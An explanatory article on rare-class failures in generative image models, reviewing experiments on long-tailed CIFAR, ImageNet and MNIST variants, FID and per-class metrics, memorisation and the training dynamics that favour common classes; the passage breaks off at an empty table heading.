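# Why generative models fail on rare classes, and how per-class scores reveal it

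## What is a rare-class failure in a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data, such as photographs, drawings, written characters or sentences, resembling the data it was trained on. Training data is usually spread unevenly across categories, called classes. A class might be a kind of animal, a written character or a named figure. A rare-class failure occurs when the model produces a class badly, or hardly ever, because the class had few examples in training. For example, a model trained on thousands of pictures of dogs and a handful of pictures of pangolins will often draw dogs well but pangolins poorly.

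### What the model learns

The training images come from a probability distribution, P_data, and the model encodes another, P_model. Training aims to make the two statistically similar (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data*). The program generates an image G(z) by transforming a random vector z. A model that takes only z as input is unconditional, and its user can't choose what it generates. A conditional model takes a second input c and returns G(z, c), where c is a class label such as "tulip" or, in text-to-image systems, a written prompt.

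In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies its images as real. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), at the ideal equilibrium the generated distribution matches the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

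Diffusion models work by removing noise. In the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made popular, training takes an image x_0, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and blends the image with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As t rises, a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so nearly nothing of the picture remains at step 1,000. A neural network takes x_t and t as input and predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Sampling starts from pure noise and works back to step 1, removing a little of the predicted noise and adding a small amount of fresh noise at each step. In a conditional model, the network also takes the label c as input.

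Most conditional diffusion models also use guidance, a sampling setting that pushes the output harder towards the requested class. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes the usual version, classifier-free guidance, as a standard for controlling these models. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, built it by hiding the label on a random share of training examples (10 or 20 percent worked about equally well), so that one network learns to denoise both with a label and without. At each sampling step the program then combines the two predictions:

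guided prediction = (1 + w) · prediction with label − w · prediction without label

With w = 0 there is no guidance. As w grows, the formula exaggerates the difference the label makes, so each image becomes a clearer example of its class, but the images as a group become more alike. Ho and Salimans warned that this loss of variety could be harmful when some parts of the data are underrepresented.

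### Long-tailed data, natural and manufactured

A plot of a real dataset's class sizes, from largest to smallest, typically has a short peak followed by a long, low tail. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, describe such data as long-tailed, meaning that a few dominant classes have most of the examples and most classes have relatively few. Researchers call the common classes the head and the rare ones the tail. The 2018 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 437,513 training images in 8,142 classes, and its largest class is 500 times the size of its smallest. In medicine, the tail can matter most. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) notes that the scarce classes in skin-lesion images may be rare but high-risk diseases.

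The imbalance ratio r measures the skew. *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation* (Song, Gim and Choi, 2025) defines it as the size of the rarest class divided by the size of the most common one, so r = 0.01 means the most common class is 100 times larger, and a smaller r means a worse imbalance. Cui and colleagues use the inverse, as does *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019), which gives the same dataset a ratio of 100.

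Natural data makes for awkward experiments. A rare species may also be an oddly shaped or badly photographed one, and nobody has a large balanced version of the collection to compare against. Researchers therefore take a balanced dataset and throw most of it away. The usual victims are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 tiny colour training photographs spread evenly over 10 or 100 classes. Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORAL*, give the rule for how many images each class keeps:

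n_i = N · r^(i/(C−1)), rounded down

Here N is the size of the largest class, C is the number of classes, and i indexes the classes from 0 to C − 1. Class 0 keeps all N images and the last class keeps rN. Each class is smaller than the one before it by the same factor.

With r = 0.01, the ten classes of CIFAR10-LT have 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images, for a total of 12,406. Airplanes are the largest class and trucks the smallest, and the three largest classes hold 79 percent of the data. At the same ratio, the classes of CIFAR100-LT range from 500 images down to 5, with 10,847 in total, and half of the hundred classes have fewer than 50. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues use "few-shot" for training on 1 to 50 samples, so by their definition half of the classes in CIFAR100-LT are few-shot, though they are trained alongside much larger ones. Some experiments use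 r = 0.001, which leaves only five truck images in CIFAR10-LT.

The number of images cut from each class depends on the order in which the dataset numbers its classes, so the scarcity of trucks is arbitrary. An experimenter can therefore train a second model on the full dataset and see how well it generates trucks when it has plenty of examples. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets* cuts only the training images and leaves the validation set balanced.

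### Four ways for a class to fail

In this literature, fidelity means how closely each generated sample resembles a real member of its class, and diversity means how much of the class's real variety the samples cover together. Detecting poor diversity requires a batch of samples, while a single image can reveal poor fidelity.

The most obvious failure is one of fidelity, in which the model generates an image nobody can identify. In *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on long-tailed data and saw that the images became less recognisable as the class became rarer.

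A generated image of a rare class can be clear but mix that class's features with those of common classes, which Rodriguez and colleagues call feature borrowing. Their example is the tulip, which has six training images in CIFAR100-LT by the formula above. One model drew small flowers in front of too much grass, and Rodriguez and colleagues trace the grass to the common animal classes. Feature borrowing is mainly a failure of fidelity, since real tulip pictures do not look like that, but a batch in which every flower has the same grassy background also lacks diversity. Qin and colleagues had designed the model that drew these tulips to help rare classes by passing them information from common ones, and the borrowing seems to come from passing too much.

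Near copies of training images, a failure called memorisation, are harder to catch because each one looks right. For a class of cabinets, which also has six training images, Qin and colleagues report that an ordinary diffusion model generated only pictures highly similar to those images. Strong guidance made the copying worse. In a mid-sized class, it produced very realistic images that almost exactly matched a training image, so fidelity was excellent but diversity collapsed. The evidence is a set of sample images that the researchers chose to print, so it shows that copying happens but gives little indication of how often.

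An unconditional model has one more way to fail, which is to leave the class out. Song and colleagues looked for this in flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that learn a smooth path from noise to image. They generated images without labels, had a pretrained classifier sort the output into classes, and compared each class's share with its true share:

error for a class = |generated share − true share| / true share

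Dividing by the true share makes an error of a given size count for more in a small class. On CIFAR10-LT, the standard method had an average error of 0.84, meaning that a class's share was wrong by 84% of its true size on average. The classifier has to assign even malformed images to a class, so the count is only as good as its guesses. In GANs, an extreme form of this failure is well known as mode collapse. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the generator as repeatedly producing a few prototypes while the variety of the real data disappears. A missing class is a failure of diversity in the output as a whole, and there is little or no output from that class whose fidelity could be judged. A conditional model cannot fail in quite this way, since it returns an image whenever a user names the class, though the image may not show what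 the user asked for.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual yardstick comes from the same paper by Heusel and colleagues. They pass the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and read off the values in its last pooling layer, just before it decides what the object is. These values, the features, are a numerical description of what the picture contains. They do the same with 50,000 generated images. For each set they compute the mean m of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is then:

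FID = ‖m_gen − m_real‖² + Tr(Σ_gen + Σ_real − 2(Σ_gen Σ_real)^(1/2))

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the two averages. It grows if the generated images show the wrong things overall. The right-hand term compares the spreads. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the exponent ½ means a matrix square root, so the term is zero when the two covariances are equal. The formula gives the exact squared distance between two Gaussian distributions. Real features may not be Gaussian, but Heusel and colleagues assumed they were for convenience. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means that the averages and covariances match.

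For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, the FID formula becomes (m_gen − m_real)² + (s_gen − s_real)². If real tulips vary with s = 2 and a model's near-identical tulips vary with s = 0.5, the second term is 2.25 even if the model's average tulip is perfect. If the model's tulips vary as much as real ones but are malformed in a consistent direction, the mean shifts and the first term rises. FID therefore reflects both fidelity and diversity without separating them, which is how Rodriguez and colleagues interpret it. Qin and colleagues group it with their diversity measures, but the formula gives little support for that classification.

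Guidance can trade one of the two qualities for the other. Ho and Salimans tried a range of values of w on small images from ImageNet, a labelled collection covering a thousand object classes. They also computed the Inception Score, which is high when a recognition network gives each image a confident label and the labels vary across the set. With no guidance, their model had an FID of 1.80 and an Inception Score of 53.7. Slight guidance, w = 0.1, improved both, to 1.55 and 66.1. At w = 4, the images were very recognisable but far too alike, with an Inception Score of 260.2 and a much worse FID of 26.22.

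FID also detects copying poorly, because researchers commonly use the training set as the "real" images. A program that replayed the training set would score zero. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 on ordinary CIFAR-10 measured that way, and 5.24 when they compared the same model's output with images held back from training. The formula also pools all images regardless of class, so a model can generate a small class badly and still get a good overall score.

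### Producing a class rarely and producing it badly

A model that rarely generates trucks may be working correctly. In CIFAR10-LT, one training image in 248 is a truck, and an unconditional model that had learned the distribution perfectly would generate trucks at that rate, as would a GAN at its ideal equilibrium. Any objection to that rate is an objection to the training data.

The distinction has a compact form. Write q for the real distribution and p for the model's, x for an image and y for its class. Qin and colleagues split the ratio between the two in this way:

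q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(x | y) / p(x | y)] · [q(y) / p(y)]

The factor q(y)/p(y) compares how often each class appears, and q(x | y)/p(x | y) compares what the images look like within a class. An unconditional model can get either one wrong. When a user asks a conditional model for a truck, the user has fixed y, so the model should be judged on whether samples from p(x | y) resemble real trucks, however rare trucks were in the training data.

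The reference images determine which of these a test measures. Song and colleagues scored unconditional models trained on long-tailed data against two reference sets. A test set with the same long tail checks whether the model has learned its training distribution, and a balanced one checks whether it can recover a balanced distribution from unbalanced data. On CIFAR10-LT, the standard method had an FID of 14.57 against the long-tailed set and 25.46 against the balanced one. On CIFAR100-LT, the two scores were close, at 25.55 and 24.39, so the balanced set does not always give the worse score. Song and colleagues used the long-tailed set for their main comparison, which is reasonable for models trained without labels. Qin and colleagues compared their class-conditional models with balanced data.

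## How much worse do rare classes come out in controlled experiments?

The simplest way to measure how much class imbalance hurts a generative model is to train one model on a balanced dataset and another on a long-tailed version of it. Qin and colleagues did this for diffusion models in 2023. They added class labels to the standard model of Ho and colleagues and tuned the guidance separately for each dataset to get the best results from every model. They then generated 50,000 images from each model and measured FID against the balanced data. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues ran the same comparison with code derived from that project and added a more severe imbalance of a thousand to one.

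| Training data | Training images | FID, Qin and colleagues | FID, Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 50,000 | 3.16 | 3.84 |
| CIFAR10-LT, r = 0.01 | 12,406 | 5.76 | 6.17 |
| CIFAR10-LT, r = 0.001 | about 9,300 | – | 13.05 |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 50,000 | 3.11 | 3.91 |
| CIFAR100-LT, r = 0.01 | 10,847 | 7.38 | 7.70 |

The two groups' scores differ by up to 0.8 points on the balanced datasets, where they should agree. Every gap between a balanced dataset and its long-tailed version is at least 2.3 points, so the damage is clearly larger than the disagreement between laboratories. But the scores depend heavily on the scoring procedure. When Qin and colleagues generated only 10,000 images and compared them with held-back photographs, the same kind of model scored 9.68 on CIFAR10-LT and 12.31 on CIFAR100-LT.

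Qin and colleagues also measured diversity with recall, roughly the share of real images that have generated images close by in feature space. Recall fell from 0.65 to 0.52 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.64 to 0.57 on CIFAR-10. A score from 0 to 1 that leans towards fidelity fell from 0.96 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.98 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Both scores fell more on CIFAR-100, which makes sense because half of its thinned classes have fewer than 50 images.

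From r = 0.01 to r = 0.001, by contrast, Rodriguez and colleagues found that recall barely changed (0.52 and 0.53), while the fidelity score dropped from 0.94 to 0.85. Diversity may have collapsed among trucks, which had only five training images at r = 0.001, but these scores pool all ten classes and could miss it.

An indirect test shows roughly how much of the missing variety the generator can supply. Qin and colleagues trained an image classifier on the full CIFAR-100, and its recall (here, the share of a class's test images that it labels correctly) was 67 percent. When the same classifier was trained on CIFAR100-LT, its recall was 39 percent. Adding 50,000 images from the ordinary diffusion model raised that to 44 percent. The generated images helped, but far less than the 39,153 real ones that the thinning had removed.

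### The curve from common to rare

Qin and colleagues also computed FID one class at a time. Their graph climbs steeply as classes become rarer.

Rodriguez and colleagues plotted the ten classes of CIFAR10-LT at both imbalance ratios, mainly to compare the ordinary model with remedies, including their own. At r = 0.001, their remedy lowered the FID for trucks by about 12 percent. By their reported percentages, two earlier remedies produced worse trucks than the ordinary model, although both scored slightly better overall.

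A curve like this is less convincing when it covers only ten classes. CIFAR10-LT always keeps 5,000 airplanes and very few trucks, so the effect of rarity is mixed with any difference in how hard the two are to generate. The CIFAR-100 version is more convincing because averaging over a hundred classes removes much of this problem. Comparing the same class across the two training sets is better still.

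### Is it the imbalance or the smaller dataset?

Dataset size confounds the comparison in the table at the start of this section. CIFAR100-LT has 10,847 images and CIFAR-100 has 50,000, so the long-tailed model learned from about a fifth of the data. Some of the rise in FID from 3.11 to 7.38 would probably have happened even if all hundred classes had shrunk equally. Neither diffusion study reports the FID of a model trained on a balanced dataset of the same reduced size.

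In *Taming the Tail in Class-Conditional GANs*, Khorram, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran that control with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN that randomly distorts its training images to make better use of a small dataset. For each long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, they built a balanced one with the same number of images. They measured FID over all ten classes and again over the four rarest (frogs, horses, ships and trucks).

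| Training data | Training images | FID, all classes | FID, four rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, full | 50,000 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Balanced, reduced | 13,996 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Long-tailed, r = 0.02 | 13,996 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| Balanced, reduced | 12,406 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Long-tailed, r = 0.01 | 12,406 | 9.0 | 24.2 |

Cutting the dataset to 12,406 images while keeping it balanced raised FID for the four rare classes by 2.4 points. Distributing the same number of images unequally raised it by another 18.5. FID differences don't add up like distances, so these are not exact shares, but dataset size explains little of the increase for the rare classes. It explains more of the increase over all ten classes, about 2 points out of 6.5.

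Even on the full balanced dataset, the four classes score slightly worse than all ten together. Khorram and colleagues suspected that the four are harder to generate, or that FID is less reliable with fewer real images to compare against. To check, they used the Kernel Inception Distance, a related measure that isn't biased by having fewer images. On balanced data, it was the same for the four classes as for all ten, but on the long-tailed set with r = 0.01, it was more than twice as high for the four.

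This control rules out the total size of the dataset as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether generated trucks are worse because the long-tailed dataset has only 50 truck images or because it has 5,000 airplane images. The reduced balanced dataset has about 1,240 images per class, while the four rarest classes in the long-tailed one have between 50 and 232. Separating the two explanations would take a third model trained on 50 images of each class.

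Rodriguez and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a balanced CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class. It generated near-identical copies of its training images, at most flipped left to right. So scarcity without imbalance is enough to cause a failure, though that failure is memorisation rather than borrowing features from common classes. They give no FID for this model. They base their argument that imbalance itself does harm on the network's internal representations.

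Two further comparisons suggest that the diffusion model, like the GAN, mostly lacked examples of the particular rare classes rather than images overall, though neither is a proper control. Going from r = 0.01 to r = 0.001 removes only about a quarter of the images in CIFAR10-LT, yet FID more than doubles, from 6.17 to 13.05. That is hard to explain by total size, since the GAN above lost three quarters of its images with the classes kept equal, and its FID rose only from 2.5 to 4.5. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on all of CIFAR-100 before fine-tuning it on CIFAR10-LT. The 50,000 extra photographs of other things improved its FID only from 5.76 to 5.39.

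### GANs and classes of two images

Most earlier work on long-tailed generation used GANs, as did the most extreme experiments. Khorram and colleagues took 7,370 flower photographs in 102 classes and removed images until the rarest classes had two each. Their baseline, a version of Projected GAN, had an FID of 9.8 overall and 21.6 on the 52 rarest classes, which had between 2 and 23 images each.

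Other datasets showed similar gaps. On a set of five kinds of room with an imbalance of a thousand to one, the baseline scored 15.0 overall and 60.2 on kitchens, the rarest class, with 50 images. On the 2019 edition of iNaturalist, which is naturally imbalanced, it scored 3.6 on all 1,010 species and 11.4 on the 210 rarest. The iNaturalist scores may make the model look better than it is, because its images were compared with the training images.

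Khorram and colleagues also reported each method's scores at its best point across two runs, because the baseline's images of rare classes on CIFAR100-LT improved for a while and then deteriorated with further training. Training the baseline GAN to the end would have produced worse images of rare classes than the tables show.

GANs seem to tolerate imbalance less well than diffusion models. On balanced CIFAR-10, StyleGAN2-ADA had a better FID (2.5) than Qin and colleagues measured for their diffusion model (3.16). On CIFAR10-LT at r = 0.01, the diffusion model did better, with an FID of 5.76 against 9.0 for the GAN. These scores come from two laboratories, so the comparison is only rough.

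*DiffBFR* (2023), a paper on restoring damaged photographs of faces, includes a small experiment that supports the same conclusion. It trained a GAN and a diffusion model of about the same size on a long-tailed version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The diffusion model roughly reproduced the share of each digit, while the GAN generated mostly common digits and almost none of a few rare ones.

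*Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) counted how often rare classes appeared in the output of several diffusion models trained on CIFAR100-LT. Two of them, DLPM and t-EDM, replace the usual Gaussian noise with noise that takes extreme values more often, a change other researchers had proposed to help with unbalanced data. These two recovered the rare classes less well than the more conventional models. The paper notes that generating classes in the right proportions is a weaker achievement than generating them well. The imbalance was also only tenfold. At that ratio, the smallest class still has 49 images and the median class 158, compared with 5 and 50 at a hundredfold, according to *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026).

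### Larger images and newer designs

The effect also seems to occur with images larger than CIFAR's 32-pixel-wide ones and with models newer than the 2020 design, though the evidence is consistent but thinner than for CIFAR. In *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) trained a more recent, transformer-based diffusion model on a long-tailed version of ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. After 900,000 training steps, it still drew poor pictures of red wine, a class with 13 training images. They also found that an older diffusion model's rare-class images clustered around the few training images in that model's feature space.

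Song and colleagues saw blurry images from two standard flow-matching models trained on CIFAR100-LT. Both results come from papers that propose a remedy and print samples from the ordinary model next to their own, which creates an incentive to choose unflattering samples from the ordinary model. The results show that the problem exists in these designs, but estimating the size of the gap requires other evidence.

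### An attribute that occurs in one class only

*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025), a study from the University of Edinburgh, unbalanced its data in another way. All classes had the same number of images, but an attribute such as colour occurred in only one of them. The study tested whether a model would learn the attribute separately from that class and apply it to others.

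Most of the experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 images spread evenly over the ten digits. The researchers tested five attributes, one at a time: green ink instead of red, fractures in the stroke, swelling, thickening and thinning. In the balanced version, half of the images of every digit had the attribute. In the skewed version, every 1 had it and no other digit did. They then repeated everything with 2 in place of 1. For a test on photographs, they took 1,448 pictures of Volkswagens and Toyotas and made a skewed version in which all the Volkswagens were white and all the Toyotas were black.

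They trained three kinds of model on each version, without labels: a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into short codes and generates new images by decoding random codes. Each model then generated 1,000 images. One classifier identified the digit or the make of car in each image, and another decided whether the attribute was present. The researchers trained both classifiers on balanced data and call them oracle classifiers because the experiment treats their answers as the truth. Each was right more than 92 percent of the time on real test images and about 5 percent less often on generated ones.

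For each class c, the researchers compared P_r, the share of images with the attribute from the model trained on skewed data, with P_u, the same share from the model trained on balanced data:

z = (P_r − P_u) / √(P_u(1 − P_u) / M)

M is the number of generated images. A z-score near zero means the skew made no detectable difference, and the researchers counted the attribute as learned if the p-value was above 0.05. They counted it as memorised if the difference was significant and in the direction of the skew. "Memorised" here means that the model has tied the attribute to the class in which it appeared, not that it has copied training images.

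The GAN trained on data in which only 1s were green drew 87 percent of its 1s in green, compared with 35 percent for the GAN trained on balanced data. The share of other digits it drew in green fell to about 1 percent.

Five attributes, two choices of special digit and ten digits to check give 100 tests per model. By the study's count, the VAE had learned the attribute in 21 of them, the GAN in 9 and the diffusion model in 1. No model learned colour for any digit. Most of the VAE's successes were on fractures, a fine detail that it may have drawn too poorly for the skew to show. A p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence of learning, since a test on few images will often miss a real difference.

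The car results fit that ranking less neatly. Every Volkswagen in the training data was white, but of the generated cars that the classifier labeled Volkswagens, only 71 percent were white for the VAE, 74 percent for the GAN and 57 percent for the diffusion model. Every Toyota in training was black, and the white shares among generated Toyotas were 24, 21 and 6 percent. The diffusion model therefore matched the training data best for Toyotas and worst for Volkswagens. Some of its 153 black Volkswagens must be Toyotas that the classifier mislabeled, but the reported error rates would explain only about 100 of them. The z-score for both makes together also implies that the reference diffusion model, trained on balanced data, made only about 27 percent of its cars white, although half of its training cars were white.

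These results are arguably not failures, because a model that had learned the skewed distribution perfectly would get the worst possible result on this test. It would draw every 1 in green and all other digits in red, matching the training data, and the test would count it as having memorised the attribute in all ten classes. It is therefore unsurprising that the diffusion model, which made the best-looking images of the three, came closest to that result.

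The researchers accept part of this. They write that they are testing whether a model can abstract an attribute from biased examples, not whether it can mimic the training distribution. They also argue that the balanced model controls for natural links between attribute and class. If 1s were naturally linked to green, the balanced model would show it too. That is a fair control for natural links, but the model trained on skewed data still has no information showing that the link in its data was accidental. For example, flamingos are pink in photographs and crows are not, and a model that generalised the colour would produce pink crows.

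Whether a model should break such a link depends on knowledge from outside the data. The Edinburgh group's example is Brugada syndrome, a rare heart disorder. Doctors see it mostly in people in their thirties and forties, but they know it also occurs in children. A hospital that wanted synthetic heart recordings of affected children would need a model to combine the pattern of the disease with an age for which its training data had few or no cases. *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* suggests that an ordinary generator trained without labels would seldom produce this combination.

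We can learn less about rare classes from this study than its title suggests, because the attribute was not scarce. One digit in ten had it, or about 6,000 images. The study is still relevant because small classes are full of accidental links of this kind. If the six cabinets in CIFAR100-LT were all brown, training would not push a diffusion model to draw a white one, however many white objects the other classes contained.

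## Why does training favour common classes?

Training adjusts a diffusion model's weights to lower one number, the average error of its noise predictions across all the training images. A rare class controls very little of that number. Let L_c be the average error on class c, and let b_c be the share of the training images that belong to it. The training loss is then:

L = Σ b_c · L_c

The loss and its gradient are both sums over classes, with each class's term multiplied by its share of the images. The gradient determines how far each weight moves at each step. The classes of CIFAR-100 run in alphabetical order, so in CIFAR100-LT the largest class is apples and the rarest is worms. With r = 0.01, apples have 500 of the 10,847 images (4.6 percent) and worms have 5 (0.046 percent). If the model's error is the same on both, reducing the error on apples by 1 percent lowers the loss by as much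 as eliminating the error on worms.

The weighting can harm rare classes because real networks use the same weights for every class and train for a limited number of steps. A change to those shared weights that helps apples a little and harms worms a lot can still lower the loss. In principle, a network with unlimited capacity could use the class label it receives as input to minimise each L_c separately, so its best prediction for worms wouldn't depend on how common worms were.

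### Five pictures of worms

Rodriguez and colleagues trained their models for 150,000 steps with 128 images in each batch. We can use these numbers to calculate how often each class comes up during training.

| | Apples | Worms |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 500 | 5 |
| Average number per batch | 5.9 | 0.059 |
| Appearances of the class in training | 885,000 | 8,850 |
| Appearances of each image | 1,770 | 1,770 |

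A worm appears in about one of every 17 batches, so between one worm and the next, the weights get about 16 updates that depend only on other classes.

Training cycles through all the images evenly, so each picture of a worm comes up as often as each picture of an apple. The worm class lacks variety, because it has only five pictures. Each time a picture comes up, it gets fresh noise at one of 1,000 levels, so at any given level the network trains on worms about nine times and on apples about 885 times.

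Memorising those five pictures is an effective way to reduce the error on them. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as the natural end point of training a sufficiently flexible network on any finite dataset. A model that reproduces its training images exactly has the lowest possible training loss. A network usually learns the general shape of the data before it memorises, so stopping training early can prevent copying. With 500 pictures of apples, the network can distinguish the features most apples share from the incidental details of single photographs, but with five pictures of worms it has little basis for doing so.

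### When a class emerges from the noise

Nicoletti and colleagues worked out mathematically how class shares affect a simplified diffusion model. Their data is a mixture of Gaussian clouds in N dimensions, where N corresponds to the number of pixel values in an image. Each class is one cloud with its own centre, variance and share b_c of the data. The model is a random-features network, which has one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training changes only the outgoing weights, which makes the course of training simple enough to solve.

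They measure noise on a continuous scale. At time t, the noisy image is

x(t) = e^(−t) · x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · ξ

where x is the clean image and ξ is Gaussian noise. Sampling runs from a large t back to t = 0. At some point on the way, the centre of a class becomes visible in the network's features as a direction of its own. For a class with a centre of typical size, this happens when e^(−2t) · N · b_c is no longer negligible. Setting that product to 1 and leaving out constants gives

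t ≈ ½ log N + ½ log b_c

with natural logarithms. If every class keeps a fixed share as N grows, the second term stays constant and becomes unimportant next to the first. All classes then become distinguishable at about the same point, t = ½ log N, which Nicoletti and colleagues call weak imbalance. Under strong imbalance, a class has a share of N^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, and becomes distinguishable only at

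t = ((1 − a)/2) · log N

If N = 10,000 and a = 0.5, the rare class makes up 1 percent of the data. The common classes then emerge at t = 4.6 and the rare one at t = 2.3. The noisy image contains the clean one at 1 percent of its original strength at t = 4.6 and at 10 percent at t = 2.3, so during sampling the clean image must become ten times as strong before the rare class emerges. By then, the common classes may already have shaped the layout of the image, which would fit the feature borrowing that Rodriguez and colleagues saw. This explanation is a guess, since the theory doesn't describe the finished images.

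Simulations with N up to 5,000 got closer to these predictions as N increased. It is less clear how well the predictions apply to the conditional generators most people use. The random-features network receives no label, so it must infer the class from the noisy image. A conditional generator has the label from the first step, which could shorten or remove the delay. Nicoletti and colleagues leave conditional models to future work.

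In this theory, even a common class emerges late if its centre lies unusually close to the origin of the data space, because its signal is weak.

### Variety within a class matters more than its size

A model also learns some classes earlier than others. In the random-features network, each pattern in the features has a strength λ, and the network learns the pattern in a time of roughly 1/(2λ), so it learns stronger patterns sooner. How much a class adds to the strength of its patterns depends on both its share of the data and how widely its members vary. Nicoletti and colleagues found that variance was the main influence on the order of learning.

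The researchers tracked the network's error on new examples of each class, which falls while the network learns the general distribution and rises again as it memorises the training data. They counted a class as learned when this error was lowest and as memorised when it returned to its starting level. They changed one property at a time in a mixture of two otherwise identical classes. When one class had twice the variance of the other, the network learned and memorised it clearly earlier. Moving a class's centre 50% farther out delayed that class by a smaller amount. Giving the classes unequal shares of the data also had a secondary effect, though a large enough imbalance could reverse the order set by variance.

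The model takes longer to learn a class with fewer examples but less time to memorise it, which shortens the period in which it can produce new members of that class. There may also be no good time to stop training, because at any given step the model may already be copying some classes while still drawing others badly. Changing the classes' shares of the training data doesn't easily fix this, because in the theory a change that brings the learning times of two classes closer together pushes their memorisation times further apart.

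Nicoletti and colleagues tested part of this on real images with a U-Net, the type of network used in most of the CIFAR experiments. They used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Sneakers vary least from pixel to pixel, so the researchers paired them with each of the other nine classes. They trained on 8,000 images per pair, with sneakers making up 25, 50 or 75 percent. Each model generated 500 images at each of 32 points during training. The researchers counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest, and a class as memorised once a third of its generated images were copies.

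The models memorised coats and bags before sneakers, which vary less. Across the nine pairs, the time gap tended to grow with the variance of the partner class. Giving the partner class a larger share of the training data generally narrowed the gap, as the theory predicts, because more examples delay memorisation. A random-features network, given only the average, variance and similarity of the real classes, reproduced the broad pattern.

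The experiment did not test the more striking predictions. It measured when copying began, not when each class became recognisable, and its imbalance never exceeded three to one, far below the strong imbalance that delays a class's emergence during sampling. But the effect of variance suggests one reason, apart from rarity, why airplanes and trucks might differ in the CIFAR10-LT curves.

### Too few images or too small a share?

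Worms are at a disadvantage both because there are only five pictures of them and because those five are a tiny share of the dataset. If the small number is responsible for the model's failure, only more pictures will help, but if the small share is responsible, changing the balance of training could help too. The GAN experiments of Khorram and colleagues did not determine which one is responsible.

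Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a class's share of the training data matters in its own right. Their evidence comes from the bottleneck of the U-Net, the narrow middle layer that holds the network's most compressed description of an image. They passed real CIFAR10-LT images through trained networks and plotted the bottleneck features in two dimensions with t-SNE. The classes formed moderately separate clusters in a network trained on balanced CIFAR-10, but in one trained on CIFAR10-LT, the clusters of rare classes lay inside those of common ones. They attribute this to common classes dominating the weight updates.

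They then trained networks on balanced datasets of 5,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 images per class. With fewer images, the points scattered out of their clusters, but no cluster appeared inside another, which was the pattern seen with rare classes. They conclude that scarcity alone makes a network memorise individual images, while imbalance makes it confuse rare classes with common ones.

The plots support that conclusion only weakly. t-SNE places images with similar features close together, but it doesn't preserve distances, and the layout depends on its settings. Two classes that overlap in the plot may be easy to separate in the original features. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the plots with UMAP and LocalMAP, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of t-SNE, but all three methods reduce many dimensions to two. A simple measure would have helped, such as how often an image's nearest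 neighbour in the original features belongs to its own class, but they report none.

The comparison between the full balanced dataset and CIFAR10-LT is more reliable than the one with small balanced datasets, because both of its plots show the same images. Fifty trucks might be hard to make out among 5,000 airplanes in any plot, but that would affect both. The plots for the small balanced datasets show different images, and the smallest dataset plotted had 100 images per class, twice the number of trucks in CIFAR10-LT.

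We also don't know whether the overlap causes the bad images. When Rodriguez and colleagues changed the training to push classes apart in the bottleneck, the images improved, but so did those on balanced CIFAR-10, where FID fell from 3.84 to 3.30. Qin and colleagues instead added a loss term that makes the network's noise predictions for different classes more alike, and FID on CIFAR100-LT fell from 7.38 to 6.26. The two methods act on different parts of the network, so the results don't contradict each other. They suggest that some sharing between classes helps a rare class, and that separation isn't always better.

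Weak separation also occurs without deliberate imbalance. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used FID to measure the distance between every pair among eight ImageNet classes, including broccoli, lemons and park benches. When a recent transformer generated the images without guidance, the generated classes were closer together than the real ones in all 28 pairs, with an average distance of 249.8 against 298.1. Moderate guidance raised the average to 310.5, slightly above the real figure. Weak separation therefore seems to be a general problem in conditional diffusion models, and imbalance may make it worse.

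### Holding the number fixed

A more direct test keeps the number of rare images constant and changes their share. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) describes such a test with a text-to-image diffusion model. The researchers chose pairs of things that never appeared together in their training data, such as a piano and a submarine. They started with a model that had not been trained on either one, trained it for 20,000 steps on separate pictures of the two, and prompted it to generate both in one image. For each of 25 captions, they used a second AI model to check whether both things were present and whether their relationship matched the caption.

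| Pair | Images of the common one | Images of the rare one | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
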